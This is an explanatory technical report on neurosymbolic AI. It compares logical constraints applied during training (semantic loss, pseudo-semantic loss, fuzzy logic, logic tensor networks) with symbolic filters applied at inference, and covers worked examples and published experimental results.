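# Logical constraints in training and symbolic filters at inference: which can change what a neural network learns?

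## Where a rule can be applied, and what counts as a learned disposition

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network until its answers fit the examples, so nobody has to write down how to tell a red light from a green one. For many tasks, people also know a requirement that every acceptable answer must meet. For example, a traffic light does not show red and green together, and the digits in a Sudoku row all differ. Such a requirement, written as a logical formula, is called a constraint or a rule. The field that combines neural networks with logic is called neurosymbolic AI.

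Engineers can apply a rule during training, where it may affect what the network learns, or they can filter the outputs of a trained network without changing the network itself. Users may see no difference, since forbidden outputs can be rare or absent either way. The difference appears when someone removes the filter or reuses the network for a task its builders did not foresee.

### Weights, training and inference

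A network turns its input into numbers (for a photograph, the brightness of each pixel) and passes them through layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function. The last layer usually produces probabilities. A sigmoid function converts one number into a value between 0 and 1, which suits a yes-or-no question such as whether the red lamp is on. A softmax converts a list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1, which suits a choice among several answers.

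Training changes the weights. The network processes some examples, and a formula called the loss converts its errors into a single number, where lower is better. The training program then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the loss, and moves the weight slightly that way. Training on one example at a time can make the weights fluctuate (Wollowski 2024, *Large Language Models*), so programs average the errors over a batch of examples before each adjustment. The cycle repeats many thousands of times.

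Inference is what happens afterwards, when people run the finished network to get outputs. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, write the two phases as two separate formulas. In the first, training searches for the weights with the lowest total loss over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs $x$ and correct answers $y$:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} L(\theta, x, y)$$

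In the second, the network predicts with $\theta^*$ and nothing else changes. Inference leaves the weights fixed because it contains no loss and no update step. (Training does not in practice find the true minimum, which will matter below.)

Language models work the same way, but they run once for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. An answer of a thousand tokens takes a thousand runs through the same weights. A prompt can change the answer a great deal, but it does so by changing the input while the weights stay the same. Outside software can also intervene between tokens.

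### A traffic light with two lamps on

The running example comes from *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024), and datasets of real driving contain the same kind of rule. A vision network receives a picture of a traffic light and outputs two probabilities, one that the red lamp is lit and one that the green lamp is lit. Suppose it outputs 0.8 for red and 0.6 for green. The rule forbids both lamps from being lit at once.

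If the two probabilities are independent, multiplying them gives the chance of each combination. Red and green together get 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Red alone gets 0.32, green alone 0.12, and a dark light 0.08. The rule permits the last three, so the network satisfies it with probability 0.52 and breaks it with probability 0.48. In general,

$$p(\text{rule holds}) = 1 - p(\text{red}) \times p(\text{green}).$$

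How a system turns its probabilities into outputs affects how often a user would see a violation. If it draws outputs at random according to those probabilities, 48 in every 100 readings of this picture break the rule. Many systems use a cut-off instead. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), for instance, describes predicting yes for a yes-or-no variable when its probability exceeds 0.5. The network then always reports both lamps on, breaking the rule, because 0.8 and 0.6 are both above the cut-off.

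Assuming that lamps are independent lets a network output one probability per lamp instead of one per combination, and twenty lamps have more than a million combinations. But two independent probabilities cannot represent "exactly one lamp is on, and it could equally be either". Setting both to 0.5 gives a probability of 0.25 to the forbidden case in which both lamps are on. Van Krieken and colleagues criticise the independence assumption for this reason, while Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires contest how much harm it does in training.

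### Where the rule can act

The earliest place to apply a rule is the loss. Training adds a penalty that grows as the network puts more probability on forbidden outputs, and a multiplier sets how heavily the penalty counts relative to ordinary errors. In the traffic-light case, the penalty pushes 0.8 or 0.6 down. It can only do so by changing weights that also process every other picture, so the network's answers elsewhere shift too. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of how such systems go wrong, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) note that engineers can discard the machinery that computed the penalty once training ends. They also note that the network can still produce forbidden outputs unless the penalty reaches exactly zero, and that even a zero penalty in training may not carry over to new inputs.

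A rule can also be a layer of the network, present in both training and use. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with a penalty, using the example of a burglar alarm that should sound if there is a burglary or an earthquake. In the penalty approach, engineers train separate predictors for "burglary", "earthquake" and "alarm" and penalise them for disagreeing, but the predictors may still disagree after training. In the layer approach, the program computes the alarm from the burglary and earthquake predictions by logic, so the alarm always matches them, though it can be wrong if the burglary prediction is wrong. For the traffic light, a layer could delete the forbidden combination and rescale the other three to add up to one, which raises the probability of red alone from 0.32 to about 0.62.

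Such a layer filters the network's output and also helps shape the weights beneath it, because the error signal passes back through the layer during training. It is harder to say how the network would behave if the layer were removed. Marconato and colleagues report a theoretical result that training to the optimum with either a penalty or a probabilistic layer produces a network whose internal predictions comply with the rule, but training rarely reaches the optimum.

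Applying a rule at the remaining places does not change the weights. While a language model is generating, software can rule out any next token that would make the rule impossible to satisfy. Van den Broeck (2024), in *(Probabilistic Circuits for) Neurosymbolic Reasoning for Large Language Models*, calls this reasoning "at generation time", as opposed to "at training time", and describes a version in which the language model gets no extra training for the rule and no instructions about it. Software can also check the finished output and accept, repair or reject it. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (2026) includes a design in which a symbolic solver repairs the predictions of an ordinary network. A repair step for the traffic light might switch off green, the lamp with the lower probability.

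| Where the rule acts | Does it shape the weights? | Is it at work during use? | Can forbidden outputs still get out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the loss | Yes | No | Yes |
| Layer kept in training and use | Yes | Yes | No, if the layer enforces the rule exactly |
| Choice of each token | No | Yes | No, if the check covers the whole rule |
| Finished output | No | Yes | No, if the check covers the whole rule |

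Researchers often sort these methods by the last column. *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary* (2026), for example, separates methods that put logic into the loss from those that guarantee satisfaction by construction. That is a sensible way to choose a method for a product, but a guarantee about outputs doesn't show what the network has learned. The network learns nothing from a perfect output filter, but may learn a good deal from a penalty that guarantees nothing. Some methods also fit more than one row. Logic tensor networks, which train on degrees of truth between 0 and 1, penalise violations during training and, according to Marconato and colleagues, apply the rule again when choosing an answer.

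### Packed glass

In this report, a learned disposition is how the bare network tends to respond across many inputs, including inputs unlike its training data. The bare network is the trained network with no rule machinery attached. A violation rate over thousands of varied pictures is therefore much better evidence of what a network has learned than a single picture with 0.48 on the forbidden case.

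A distinction from the philosophy of dispositions fits the engineering problem well. The stock example of a disposition is fragility. By the obvious definition, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls this view the Simple Conditional Analysis. *How To Speak of The Colors* (Johnston, 1992) gives a counterexample. When a glass cup shatters, a few bonds break, the cup deforms, and then many bonds break. If a packing company puts a support inside the cup that stops it deforming, the cup would survive a blow, yet Johnston holds that it "is still fragile". The packing masks the fragility, and without the packing the cup would break.

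Annealing, by contrast, changes the glass itself. Glass-blowers anneal a new joint to make it less fragile, an example Lewis (1997) uses in *Finkish Dispositions*. Bird (2004), in *Antidotes all the way down?*, makes the same distinction with poison. An antidote may work by changing the body of the person who takes it, leaving the poison as it was. Bird also imagines an irascible man who thinks anger is a sin. If he takes a fast-acting drug that makes him placid, he stops being irascible for a while, whereas if he only keeps himself from speaking angrily, he is still irascible but does not show it.

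Filtering a finished network's output is like packing a fragile cup, because it leaves the network itself unchanged. Training with a penalty is more like annealing the glass, because it is meant to change the network, though whether it does so has to be tested. A packed cup does survive the post, and a network with a reliable filter does tend to obey the rule, but that tendency belongs to the whole system. Lewis gives the similar example of Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to bother because he has a very big brother. Lewis attributes the disposition that protects Willie to the brother.

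According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen reply that a packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing, which is a different disposition. Lewis suspected that the disagreement might be only one of "book-keeping", but Bird thinks more is at stake. If we redefine a poison as something that kills in the absence of any antidote to any poison, we cannot explain the death of someone who takes an antidote to arsenic and then dies of a cobra bite. The venom killed them by being poisonous, but the redefined disposition does not apply because an antidote was present, even though it did not work against the venom. We don't need to settle this dispute for neural networks, because the definition above specifies the unpacked condition and both sides agree that the glass would break if struck without its packing.

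A harder case arises when whatever masks a disposition is inside the network itself. Training might leave a network's tendency to break the rule in place and add other weights that cancel it. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird discuss a similar idea about people, that they have a simple disposition to follow a rule which their other dispositions sometimes mask. They reject it because some of the interfering dispositions are relatively permanent and intrinsic to the person. By that standard, a network with cancelling weights has become one that follows the rule and has no masked disposition to break it. But other philosophers allow masks to be intrinsic, and further training can change the cancelling weights, so it is worth testing whether they still cancel the tendency afterwards.

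### Four tests

The removal test takes away the rule machinery and counts how often the bare network breaks the rule. Adding a filter or a token mask to a finished network doesn't change its weights, so the result is known in advance. The traffic-light network, for example, assigns 0.48 to the forbidden case whether the filter is on or off. Training the network on the filtered outputs may change the result. For penalties and layers, the result can only be found by experiment. If the network passes, the rule-following is in its weights.

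Passing the removal test does not show that a network learned the disposition from the rule. *Constraint-aware Learning of Probabilistic Sequential Models for Multi-Label Classification* (2025) reports that models can often learn constraints from the data alone. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* likewise suggests that the ordinary classification loss probably helps keep models from assigning probability to invalid combinations. A fair removal test therefore needs a second network for comparison, trained on the same data without the rule.

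The transfer test checks whether the network still follows the rule on new kinds of input, or follows related rules too. Passing shows that it has learned something more general than a fit to its training examples. In a 2022 result that Van den Broeck presents, researchers trained BERT, an early language model, on simple logic puzzles. It scored almost 100% on new puzzles generated in the same way, but failed on puzzles from the same problem space generated in another way. The researchers proved that some setting of BERT's weights solves such puzzles correctly, up to a certain depth. BERT had instead learned to rely on statistical hints, such as the number of rules in a puzzle, since a statement is more likely to be provable when there are more rules to prove it with. BERT is long obsolete, but Marconato and colleagues were still warning in 2026 that neurosymbolic models can behave erratically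 on unfamiliar data while complying with their rules.

The concept test checks whether the network's internal variables have the meanings they are given in the rule. Passing shows that the network is obeying the rule about lamps, and not another rule with the same logical form. In the traffic light example, if the two outputs are swapped so that the "red" variable responds to green lamps and the "green" variable to red ones, the probability of a violation is still 0.48. The rule is symmetric in red and green, so training on the rule alone could not reveal the swap, and a separate check is needed. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a set of constraints may allow several assignments of meaning even when the network satisfies all of them.

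The persistence test checks whether rule-following survives further training. Passing shows that learning something else does not easily undo the rule-following. Suppose a penalty has brought the traffic-light network's violations close to zero, and its owners then train it on night-time photographs without the penalty. Every update changes the weights that the penalty adjusted, and the new loss does not penalize the network for reporting red and green together.

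## Semantic loss: training on the probability that a rule holds

To add a rule to the loss, engineers need a number that measures how badly the network's output breaks the rule. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) defines this penalty as the negative logarithm of the probability that the output satisfies the rule. This semantic loss is zero when the network is certain to obey the rule, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero.

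Suppose a rule $\alpha$ concerns several yes-or-no variables, and the network outputs a probability $p_i$ that variable $i$ is true. Then

$$L(\alpha, p) = -\ln \sum_{x \,\models\, \alpha} \;\prod_{i:\, x_i = 1} p_i \prod_{i:\, x_i = 0} (1 - p_i)$$

The sum runs over every combination $x$ of true and false values that satisfies the rule. The products give the probability of each combination, assuming the variables are independent.

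The traffic-light network, with red at 0.8 and green at 0.6, satisfies its rule with probability 0.52, so its loss is −ln 0.52 = 0.654. Writing $r$ and $g$ for the two probabilities, the loss is $-\ln(1 - rg)$, and its gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r} = \frac{g}{1 - rg} = \frac{0.6}{0.52} \approx 1.15, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial g} = \frac{r}{1 - rg} = \frac{0.8}{0.52} \approx 1.54.$$

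Training moves against the gradient, so it lowers both probabilities. It pushes harder on green, the less likely label, because lowering green's probability by 0.01 reduces the probability of the forbidden case by 0.008, compared with 0.006 for red.

The network computes a score for each lamp and passes it through a sigmoid to get these probabilities. The sigmoid is flatter near 0 and 1, so the gradient shrinks more for red than for green, to 0.18 for red's score and 0.37 for green's. Subtracting these gradients from the scores would lower red's probability to 0.77 and green's to 0.51, and the rule would then hold with probability 0.61. A second step would lower green's probability to 0.43. A system with a cut-off at 0.5 would then report only the red lamp, although the loss would still be 0.38.

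This calculation does not depend on which lamp is really lit. If the green lamp is lit, the penalty pushes the network towards the wrong answer, and the ordinary loss on labelled pictures has to correct this. Xu and colleagues therefore add the semantic loss to the ordinary loss, with a multiplier they set between 0.005 and 0.5 depending on the task.

### Equivalent formulas and the uniqueness theorem

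An engineer could write the traffic-light rule as "red is off or green is off", as "it is false that both are on", or as a list of the three permitted combinations. The loss is the same, because the sum depends only on which combinations the formula permits. Xu and colleagues derive this from an axiom they call monotonicity, under which a rule's loss is at least as high as that of any rule it implies. Equivalent formulas imply each other, so their losses must be equal. In fuzzy logic, the main alternative, equivalent formulas can have different losses. When Xu and colleagues tried a fuzzy penalty for "exactly one class is true", one version of the formula gave a constant value and another stayed within 0.01 of that constant, so neither gave the network anything to learn from.

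Most of the other axioms assume little. A rule that is always true has zero loss. A rule that fixes a single variable has the same loss as an ordinary label for that variable, up to a multiplier. Renaming variables doesn't change the loss, and losses for rules about separate variables add up. The last axiom requires that when two rules cannot both hold, their losses, once converted back from logarithms, add up like probabilities. Together the axioms make the converted loss behave exactly as a probability does, so semantic loss is the only function that satisfies them, apart from a constant multiplier.

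One of the theorem's axioms adds the losses of separate variables. This amounts to multiplying their probabilities, so the axiom already treats the variables as independent. Anyone who objects to the independence assumption can reject the axiom, and without it the uniqueness result no longer follows.

### Weighted model counting

Adding up the probabilities of all the combinations that satisfy a formula is called weighted model counting, since logicians call a satisfying combination a model. This is quick for two lamps, but in general it is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as any problem of counting solutions that a computer can check quickly. If every probability is 0.5, each combination of $n$ variables has weight $1/2^n$, so multiplying the weighted count by $2^n$ gives the number of solutions (for the traffic light, 0.75 × 4 = 3). A fast method for weighted counting would therefore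 count the solutions of any formula. Training also has to repeat the weighted count after every update, because the probabilities change.

The standard remedy is to compile the formula into a circuit before training starts. For example, "red is off or green is off" can be rewritten as "red is off, or red is on and green is off", which has probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52. Addition works here because the two alternatives cannot both be true, a property called determinism. Multiplication works because the two parts joined by "and" share no variables, a property called decomposability. Adding the probabilities in the original formula would give 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, which is too high because it counts twice the case where both are off.

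A compiler can put any formula into this form. It can, for example, pick a variable, split the formula into the cases where that variable is true and where it is false, simplify each case and repeat. Every "and" then becomes a multiplication and every "or" an addition. One pass up the circuit gives the probability that the rule holds, and one pass down gives the gradient for every variable. Both take time proportional to the size of the circuit, which can be reused for every training example. For "exactly one of $n$ classes", Xu and colleagues report that this kind of reasoning cuts the work from about $n^2$ steps to about $n$.

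For some rules, the circuit itself is very large. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023) point out in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* that its size can grow exponentially, and that the order in which the compiler splits the variables can make an exponential difference to that size. Finding the best order is NP-hard in general, but compilers have search methods that usually find good ones.

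### Bounds for rules that will not compile

When compilation takes too long, engineers can stop early and use the solutions found so far, which give a lower bound on the probability that the rule holds. Dierckx, Dubray and Nijssen (2025), in *Learning from Logical Constraints with Lower- and Upper-Bound Arithmetic Circuits*, show that a good bound on the probability can still give a bad gradient. Their example is the rule "($x_1$ is false or $x_3$ is true) and ($x_2$ is true or $x_3$ is true)", where $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are true with probabilities 0.99, 0.5 and 0.65. The rule holds with probability 0.65175, and a partly compiled circuit gives 0.6485. But the true gradient for $x_1$ is −0.175 and the partial circuit's is +0.15, so training on the partial circuit would move the probability of $x_1$ in the wrong direction.

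Their remedy also uses the rule-breaking combinations that the compiler finds during its search. Subtracting the weight of those combinations from 1 gives an upper bound, here 0.6535, with a gradient of −0.35. The average of the two gradients is −0.10, which has the right sign. Dierckx and colleagues prove a limit on how far this average can be from the true gradient, and the limit tightens as the two circuits come to agree. In their experiments, circuits partially compiled in less than 150 seconds generalised as well as fully compiled ones, or better. Those experiments fitted the parameters of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities. The same researchers' plain-language article, *Learning from logical constraints with lower- and upper-bound arithmetic circuits* (AIhub, 2026), lists tests on complete neurosymbolic systems as future work. In it, they also warn that the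 averaged gradient can still be misaligned with the true one and slow or destabilise training.

An earlier paper, *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024), is more encouraging about sampling. It proves that estimating these gradients is intractable in general but becomes tractable during training, when a constant number of sampled solutions is enough for strong guarantees.

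### What the first networks learned

Semantic loss is used only during training and adds nothing to the finished network, so any test of that network shows how it performs with the loss removed. For each task, Xu and colleagues also trained a comparison network without the loss, which makes their results unusually useful here despite their age.

In the hardest task, a small network had to find the shortest path between two points on a 4-by-4 grid with a third of the connections removed. It gave a yes or no for each of the grid's 24 connections, and the rule required the chosen ones to form a valid path between the two points. Of the 1,600 examples, 60% were for training. Without semantic loss, the network got 85.91% of individual connections right on test data, but only 6.99% of its answers were valid paths. With semantic loss, 69.89% were valid paths, though accuracy on individual connections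 fell slightly, to 83.14%. The share of answers that were exactly right rose from 5.62% to 28.51%, so about 41% of the answers given with semantic loss were valid paths but not the right ones.

Another task used the sushi preferences of 5,000 people. From a person's ranking of six kinds of sushi, the network had to predict their ranking of four others, using 16 yes-or-no outputs such as "item 2 is in third place". Only 24 of the 65,536 possible combinations of answers are valid rankings. Adding semantic loss raised the share of predictions that were valid rankings from 2.72% to 55.28%, and the share that were exactly correct from 1.01% to 13.59%.

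In both tasks, the networks had not learned the rule from the labelled data alone, and the penalty changed their weights in a way that generalized to unseen examples. But the test examples came from the same source as the training examples, so these results provide little evidence about transfer to unfamiliar inputs. The researchers also chose simple networks and very difficult rules to make the effect of the loss visible.

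Their image-classification results look just as impressive but are weaker evidence about rules. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network with only 100 labelled images reached 78.46% accuracy, and adding semantic loss for "exactly one class is true" raised this to 98.38%. A final softmax layer already enforces that rule. The loss added pressure to make confident decisions about thousands of unlabelled images. A penalty for uncertainty that involved no logic reached 96.27%. With labels for every image, semantic loss made almost no difference.

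Recent results in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* fit the same pattern. Semantic loss raised average F1 (a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed answers and false alarms) by at most 0.02, but the gain on Sudoku, one of the most tightly constrained tasks, was 0.11 to 0.15. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) offers a partial explanation. A rule that is hard to satisfy by chance can produce a larger gradient when the network breaks it.

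Even the successful networks produced invalid outputs for about 30% of the paths and 45% of the rankings. The networks don't use the rule at inference, and training never measured the loss on the new inputs. If a network's semantic loss averaged 0.01 on its training pictures, sampled readings of those pictures would break the rule at most about 1% of the time. That average sets no limit on how often the network would break the rule on a different kind of picture, such as one taken in fog.

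### What independence does to learning

The traffic-light loss, $-\ln(1 - rg)$, reaches zero only if $r$ or $g$ is zero, so the network has to become certain that a particular lamp is off. Van Krieken and colleagues proved in 2024 that, more generally, a network with independent outputs has zero semantic loss only when it is certain of enough variables to guarantee the rule, whatever the values of the others. For some rules, such as "exactly one lamp is on", the zero-loss solutions are also isolated points, so a network at the wrong one must pass through higher losses to reach another.

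Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires disputed this with an experiment. They represented each lamp by a handwritten digit, a one for lit and a zero for unlit, and trained one network per lamp on 3,200 pairs of digits. The only feedback was whether each pair obeyed the rule. The networks learned to recognise almost perfectly whether each lamp was lit, even though their outputs were independent. But when the researchers removed the pairs labelled as breaking the rule from the training data, the networks classified both lamps as unlit for every pair, including pairs with both lamps lit. They concluded that the lack of negative examples, rather than independence, causes the bias.

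They are right about their own setting, but a penalty for a rule that always holds usually has no negative examples. A road dataset, for instance, contains few pictures of traffic lights showing red and green together. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, every correct answer was a valid path, a valid ranking or a single class. The ordinary loss on labelled examples kept those networks from collapsing, and Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires note that the 2024 analysis does not cover a penalty used alongside such a loss. Still, a violation rate means little without an accuracy figure, because a collapsed network never breaks the rule and would pass a removal test perfectly, even though it has learned nothing about traffic lights.

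*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) continued the dispute with a task in which the feedback is ambiguous. A network sees two digits, each a zero or a one, and training tells it only whether they differ. All 20 training runs learned to answer correctly, but 11 of them did so by reading every zero as a one and every one as a zero, which is an example of a reasoning shortcut. Ideally the network would give each reading a probability of one half. Independent outputs cannot express this, or that exactly one of two lamps is on and it could equally be either. A network with a single output for each pair, trained with a loss that rewards spreading the probability, learned to divide it evenly between the two valid readings.

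Assuming independence can therefore work well when the data determine which answer is right, but it hides the uncertainty when they do not. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) calls the assumption a modelling choice and points out that DeepProbLog, a language for combining networks with probabilistic logic, can express dependent variables by giving them shared causes. Van Krieken and colleagues accept this but reply that researchers usually test systems on fixed programs without such additions.

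### Rules about text

Language models violate the independence assumption because each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. The probability that the twentieth token is a particular swear word is a sum over every possible run of nineteen earlier tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{89}$ such runs. For such models, even the probability of a single variable is #P-hard to compute, so a compact circuit for the rule is no longer enough to compute the semantic loss efficiently.

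The probability that a rule holds is much easier to compute for the next token alone, because software can add up the probabilities of the tokens the rule permits. *Constraint-Aware Training* (2026) shows that the ordinary language-model loss already includes a term based on this sum. Suppose the correct next token has probability 0.45 and the permitted tokens together have 0.9. The ordinary loss is −ln 0.45 = 0.80, which splits into −ln 0.9 = 0.11, the semantic loss for "the next token is permitted", and −ln 0.5 = 0.69, the loss for choosing correctly among the permitted tokens. A model trained on text that obeys a rule is therefore under some pressure to learn the rule, even if nobody writes it down.

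For rules about whole passages, Ahmed and colleagues developed an approximation called pseudo-semantic loss. Suppose a model reads the traffic light by writing two words, the state of the red lamp and then of the green. It gives 0.4 to on-on, 0.4 to on-off, 0.15 to off-on and 0.05 to off-off, so the true probability that the rule holds is 0.6. The method first draws one output from the model, say on-off. It then computes the model's probability for every variant that differs from this output in one word, here off-off and on-on.

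Comparing the variants at each position gives the probability of each word when the other words stay fixed. Red is on with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.05) = 0.89 when green is off, and green is on with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.5 when red is on. The method treats these two numbers as independent and feeds them into the usual circuit, which gives 1 − 0.89 × 0.5 = 0.56 as the probability that the rule holds near this output. The loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, 0.59. Training lowers the loss by moving probability away from nearby outputs that break the rule.

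The approximation describes only the neighbourhood of one output. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, Ahmed and colleagues measured a gap of about 4.8 bits between the approximation and the model's distribution near a sample. They consider this gap small but say it is unclear what guarantees the method has in general.

On Sudokus with ten empty cells, a network that filled in the cells one after another solved 22.4% of the test puzzles without pseudo-semantic loss and 28.2% with it. Since each puzzle has only one solution, the remaining 71.8% of the answers broke the rules. Networks were also trained to find the optimal route from corner to corner on maps from the game Warcraft II. Pseudo-semantic loss raised the share of valid routes from 76.6% to 79.0%, and the share of optimal routes from 62% to 66%. Changing the type of network raised validity more. A network that predicted all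 parts of the route independently produced valid routes 56.9% of the time, or 61.2% with ordinary semantic loss. A network that took earlier steps into account when choosing each new one reached 76.6% without any rule in its training.

### Training against a word list, and banning the words

The experiment on toxic language directly compares training with filtering. Ahmed and colleagues used the rule that no word from a list of swear words and slurs may appear in the text. Splitting the listed words into tokens, with and without a space in front, gave 871 different tokens. Many of these are harmless on their own and form a listed word only in combination, so the rule applies to whole words rather than single tokens.

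The training extended SGEAT, an existing method in which a model is trained on its own less toxic output. GPT-2 generated 100,000 passages without a prompt, and Perspective API, an automated toxicity scorer, rated them. The researchers trained the model further on the less toxic half in the ordinary way. They applied pseudo-semantic loss to the more toxic half, reasoning that small changes to a toxic sentence usually leave it toxic. To save memory, they considered only the 10 most likely harmless words and the 470 most likely toxic ones at each position.

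Each model generated 25 continuations for each of almost 100,000 prompts. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. The "words banned" columns give the results with a filter that sets the probability of the listed words to zero during generation.

| Model | All prompts | All prompts, words banned | Toxic prompts | Toxic prompts, words banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
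| GPT-2 | 34.11% | 27.92% | 67.27% | 57.86% |
| SGEAT | 14.05% | 10.73% | 35.72% | 27.05% |
| SGEAT with pseudo-semantic loss | 9.80% | 9.20% | 20.07% | 18.71% |

Banning the words did little to make the original model less toxic, because text can be toxic without containing any of them. Training with the word list reduced toxicity far more. The trained model without a filter was less toxic overall than SGEAT with one, and adding the filter barely changed the result. The trained model avoided toxic text more broadly than the list required, which is some evidence that training on the written rule transferred to a related one. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only a little, from 25.85 to 28.14, slightly less than with SGEAT alone.

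The logic's contribution to this improvement is less certain. Most of the improvement, from 34.11% to 14.05%, came from SGEAT, which uses no rule. The version with pseudo-semantic loss also learned from the toxic passages, which SGEAT discards. A fair comparison would need a third model that learned to avoid those passages without the word list, which the experiment did not include. The same scorer selected the training text and judged the results, so the models may have partly learned its quirks. The experiment also measured toxicity rather than how often the listed words appeared, so it is an indirect removal test for the rule.

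Researchers have since used semantic loss to fine-tune language models newer than GPT-2 so that their answers are logically consistent. *On Semantic Loss Fine-Tuning Approach for Preventing Model Collapse in Causal Reasoning* (2026) adapts the method to questions about cause and effect. These methods all adjust a model that has already learned from ordinary text. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* gives a reason to doubt that rules could replace that first stage of training: real text specifies every token, so it already constrains the model as tightly as possible, and a looser rule may give the model less to learn from.

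## Fuzzy logic and logic tensor networks: training on degrees of truth

Semantic loss needs the probability of a whole formula, which can take a very large circuit to compute. Fuzzy logic takes less computation because it calculates the truth of a formula from the truth of its parts, so the work grows only with the formula's length. Each statement gets a degree of truth from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true), and arithmetic replaces "and", "or" and "not". A network's outputs already lie between 0 and 1, so engineers can treat them as degrees of truth and train the network to raise the formula's degree of truth.

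### Three versions of "and"

"Not *a*" is usually 1 − *a*. For "and", fuzzy logicians use a t-norm, a function of two degrees of truth. Order and grouping don't affect its result, which never falls when an input rises and equals *a* when the inputs are *a* and 1. Many functions meet these conditions. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2024) lists the three below as the most used. Each "or" follows from its "and", since "*a* or *b*" means that *a* and *b* are not both false.

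The last three columns apply each version to the traffic-light network, which gives red a probability of 0.8 and green 0.6. They show the degree of truth of the rule "red and green are not both on" and how fast it rises as each lamp's probability falls.

| Version | *a* and *b* | *a* or *b* | Truth of the rule | Push on red | Push on green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | *ab* | *a* + *b* − *ab* | 0.52 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
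| Gödel | the smaller | the larger | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Łukasiewicz | *a* + *b* − 1, but at least 0 | *a* + *b*, but at most 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The product version matches the probability under independence and gives green the larger gradient. The Gödel version gives only green a gradient, because its result is the smaller number. The Łukasiewicz version gives both the same gradient.

The values 0.4 and 0.6 are also bounds on a probability. If red is on 80% of the time and green 60%, both are on between 40% and 60% of the time, depending on how much those times overlap. The rule therefore holds at least 40% of the time, which is the Gödel value, and at most 60%, which is the Łukasiewicz value.

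This optimism matters when both outputs are 0.5. The Łukasiewicz "and" is then 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, so the rule counts as completely true and the network gets no penalty. Giving no penalty would be right if exactly one lamp were always on, but a system that samples the two lamps independently would break the rule a quarter of the time.

A system with a cut-off of 0.5 is safer here, because two numbers that add up to at most 1 cannot both exceed 0.5. This protection disappears for longer rules. Suppose a rule forbids three lamps from all being on, and the network gives each a probability of 0.6. The Łukasiewicz "and" of the three is 1.8 − 2, which is negative and therefore set to 0. The rule again counts as completely true, even though the system reports all three lamps on.

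### Building a logic tensor network

A logic tensor network applies these operations to first-order logic, which can express rules about every object in a collection or at least one of them. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) sets out the method in full.

Logic tensor networks represent every object as a vector, which is a list of numbers. A photograph's vector contains the brightness values of its pixels. When there are no measurements of an object, training can find its vector. In one example, 14 people start as random vectors of five numbers each, which training then adjusts. A predicate, such as "*x* shows a red light", becomes a small network that takes a vector and outputs a degree of truth. Fuzzy operations, usually the product version, join predicates into formulas.

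The system evaluates "for every *x*" by computing the formula's truth $a_i$ for each of $n$ examples and averaging:

$$\text{truth}(\forall x\, \phi) = 1 - \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-a_i)^p\right)^{1/p}$$

Suppose the traffic-light rule has truth 0.52, 0.9 and 1 on three photographs. With $p = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary average, 0.81. It gives 0.72 with $p = 2$ and 0.60 with $p = 6$. As $p$ grows, the result approaches the lowest value, 0.52, so engineers choose a high $p$ for rules that should have no exceptions. "There is an *x*" uses a similar average weighted towards the highest value.

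The knowledge base also includes labels as formulas, such as "photograph 17 shows a red light". The system combines the truth values of all the formulas into one satisfaction score, and the loss is 1 minus that score. Gradients flow back through the averages and fuzzy operations to the predicate networks and any trainable vectors.

Because labels and rules share one score, either can outweigh the other. In the example of the 14 people, the knowledge base contains the rule that smoking causes cancer and the facts that two people smoke but do not have cancer. Training slightly changed the degrees of truth the system assigned to the facts about those two. It also left another rule, that smoking spreads between friends, partly unsatisfied because too many facts contradicted it. For six people without cancer data, the system inferred cancer from smoking.

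### Learning digits from their sums

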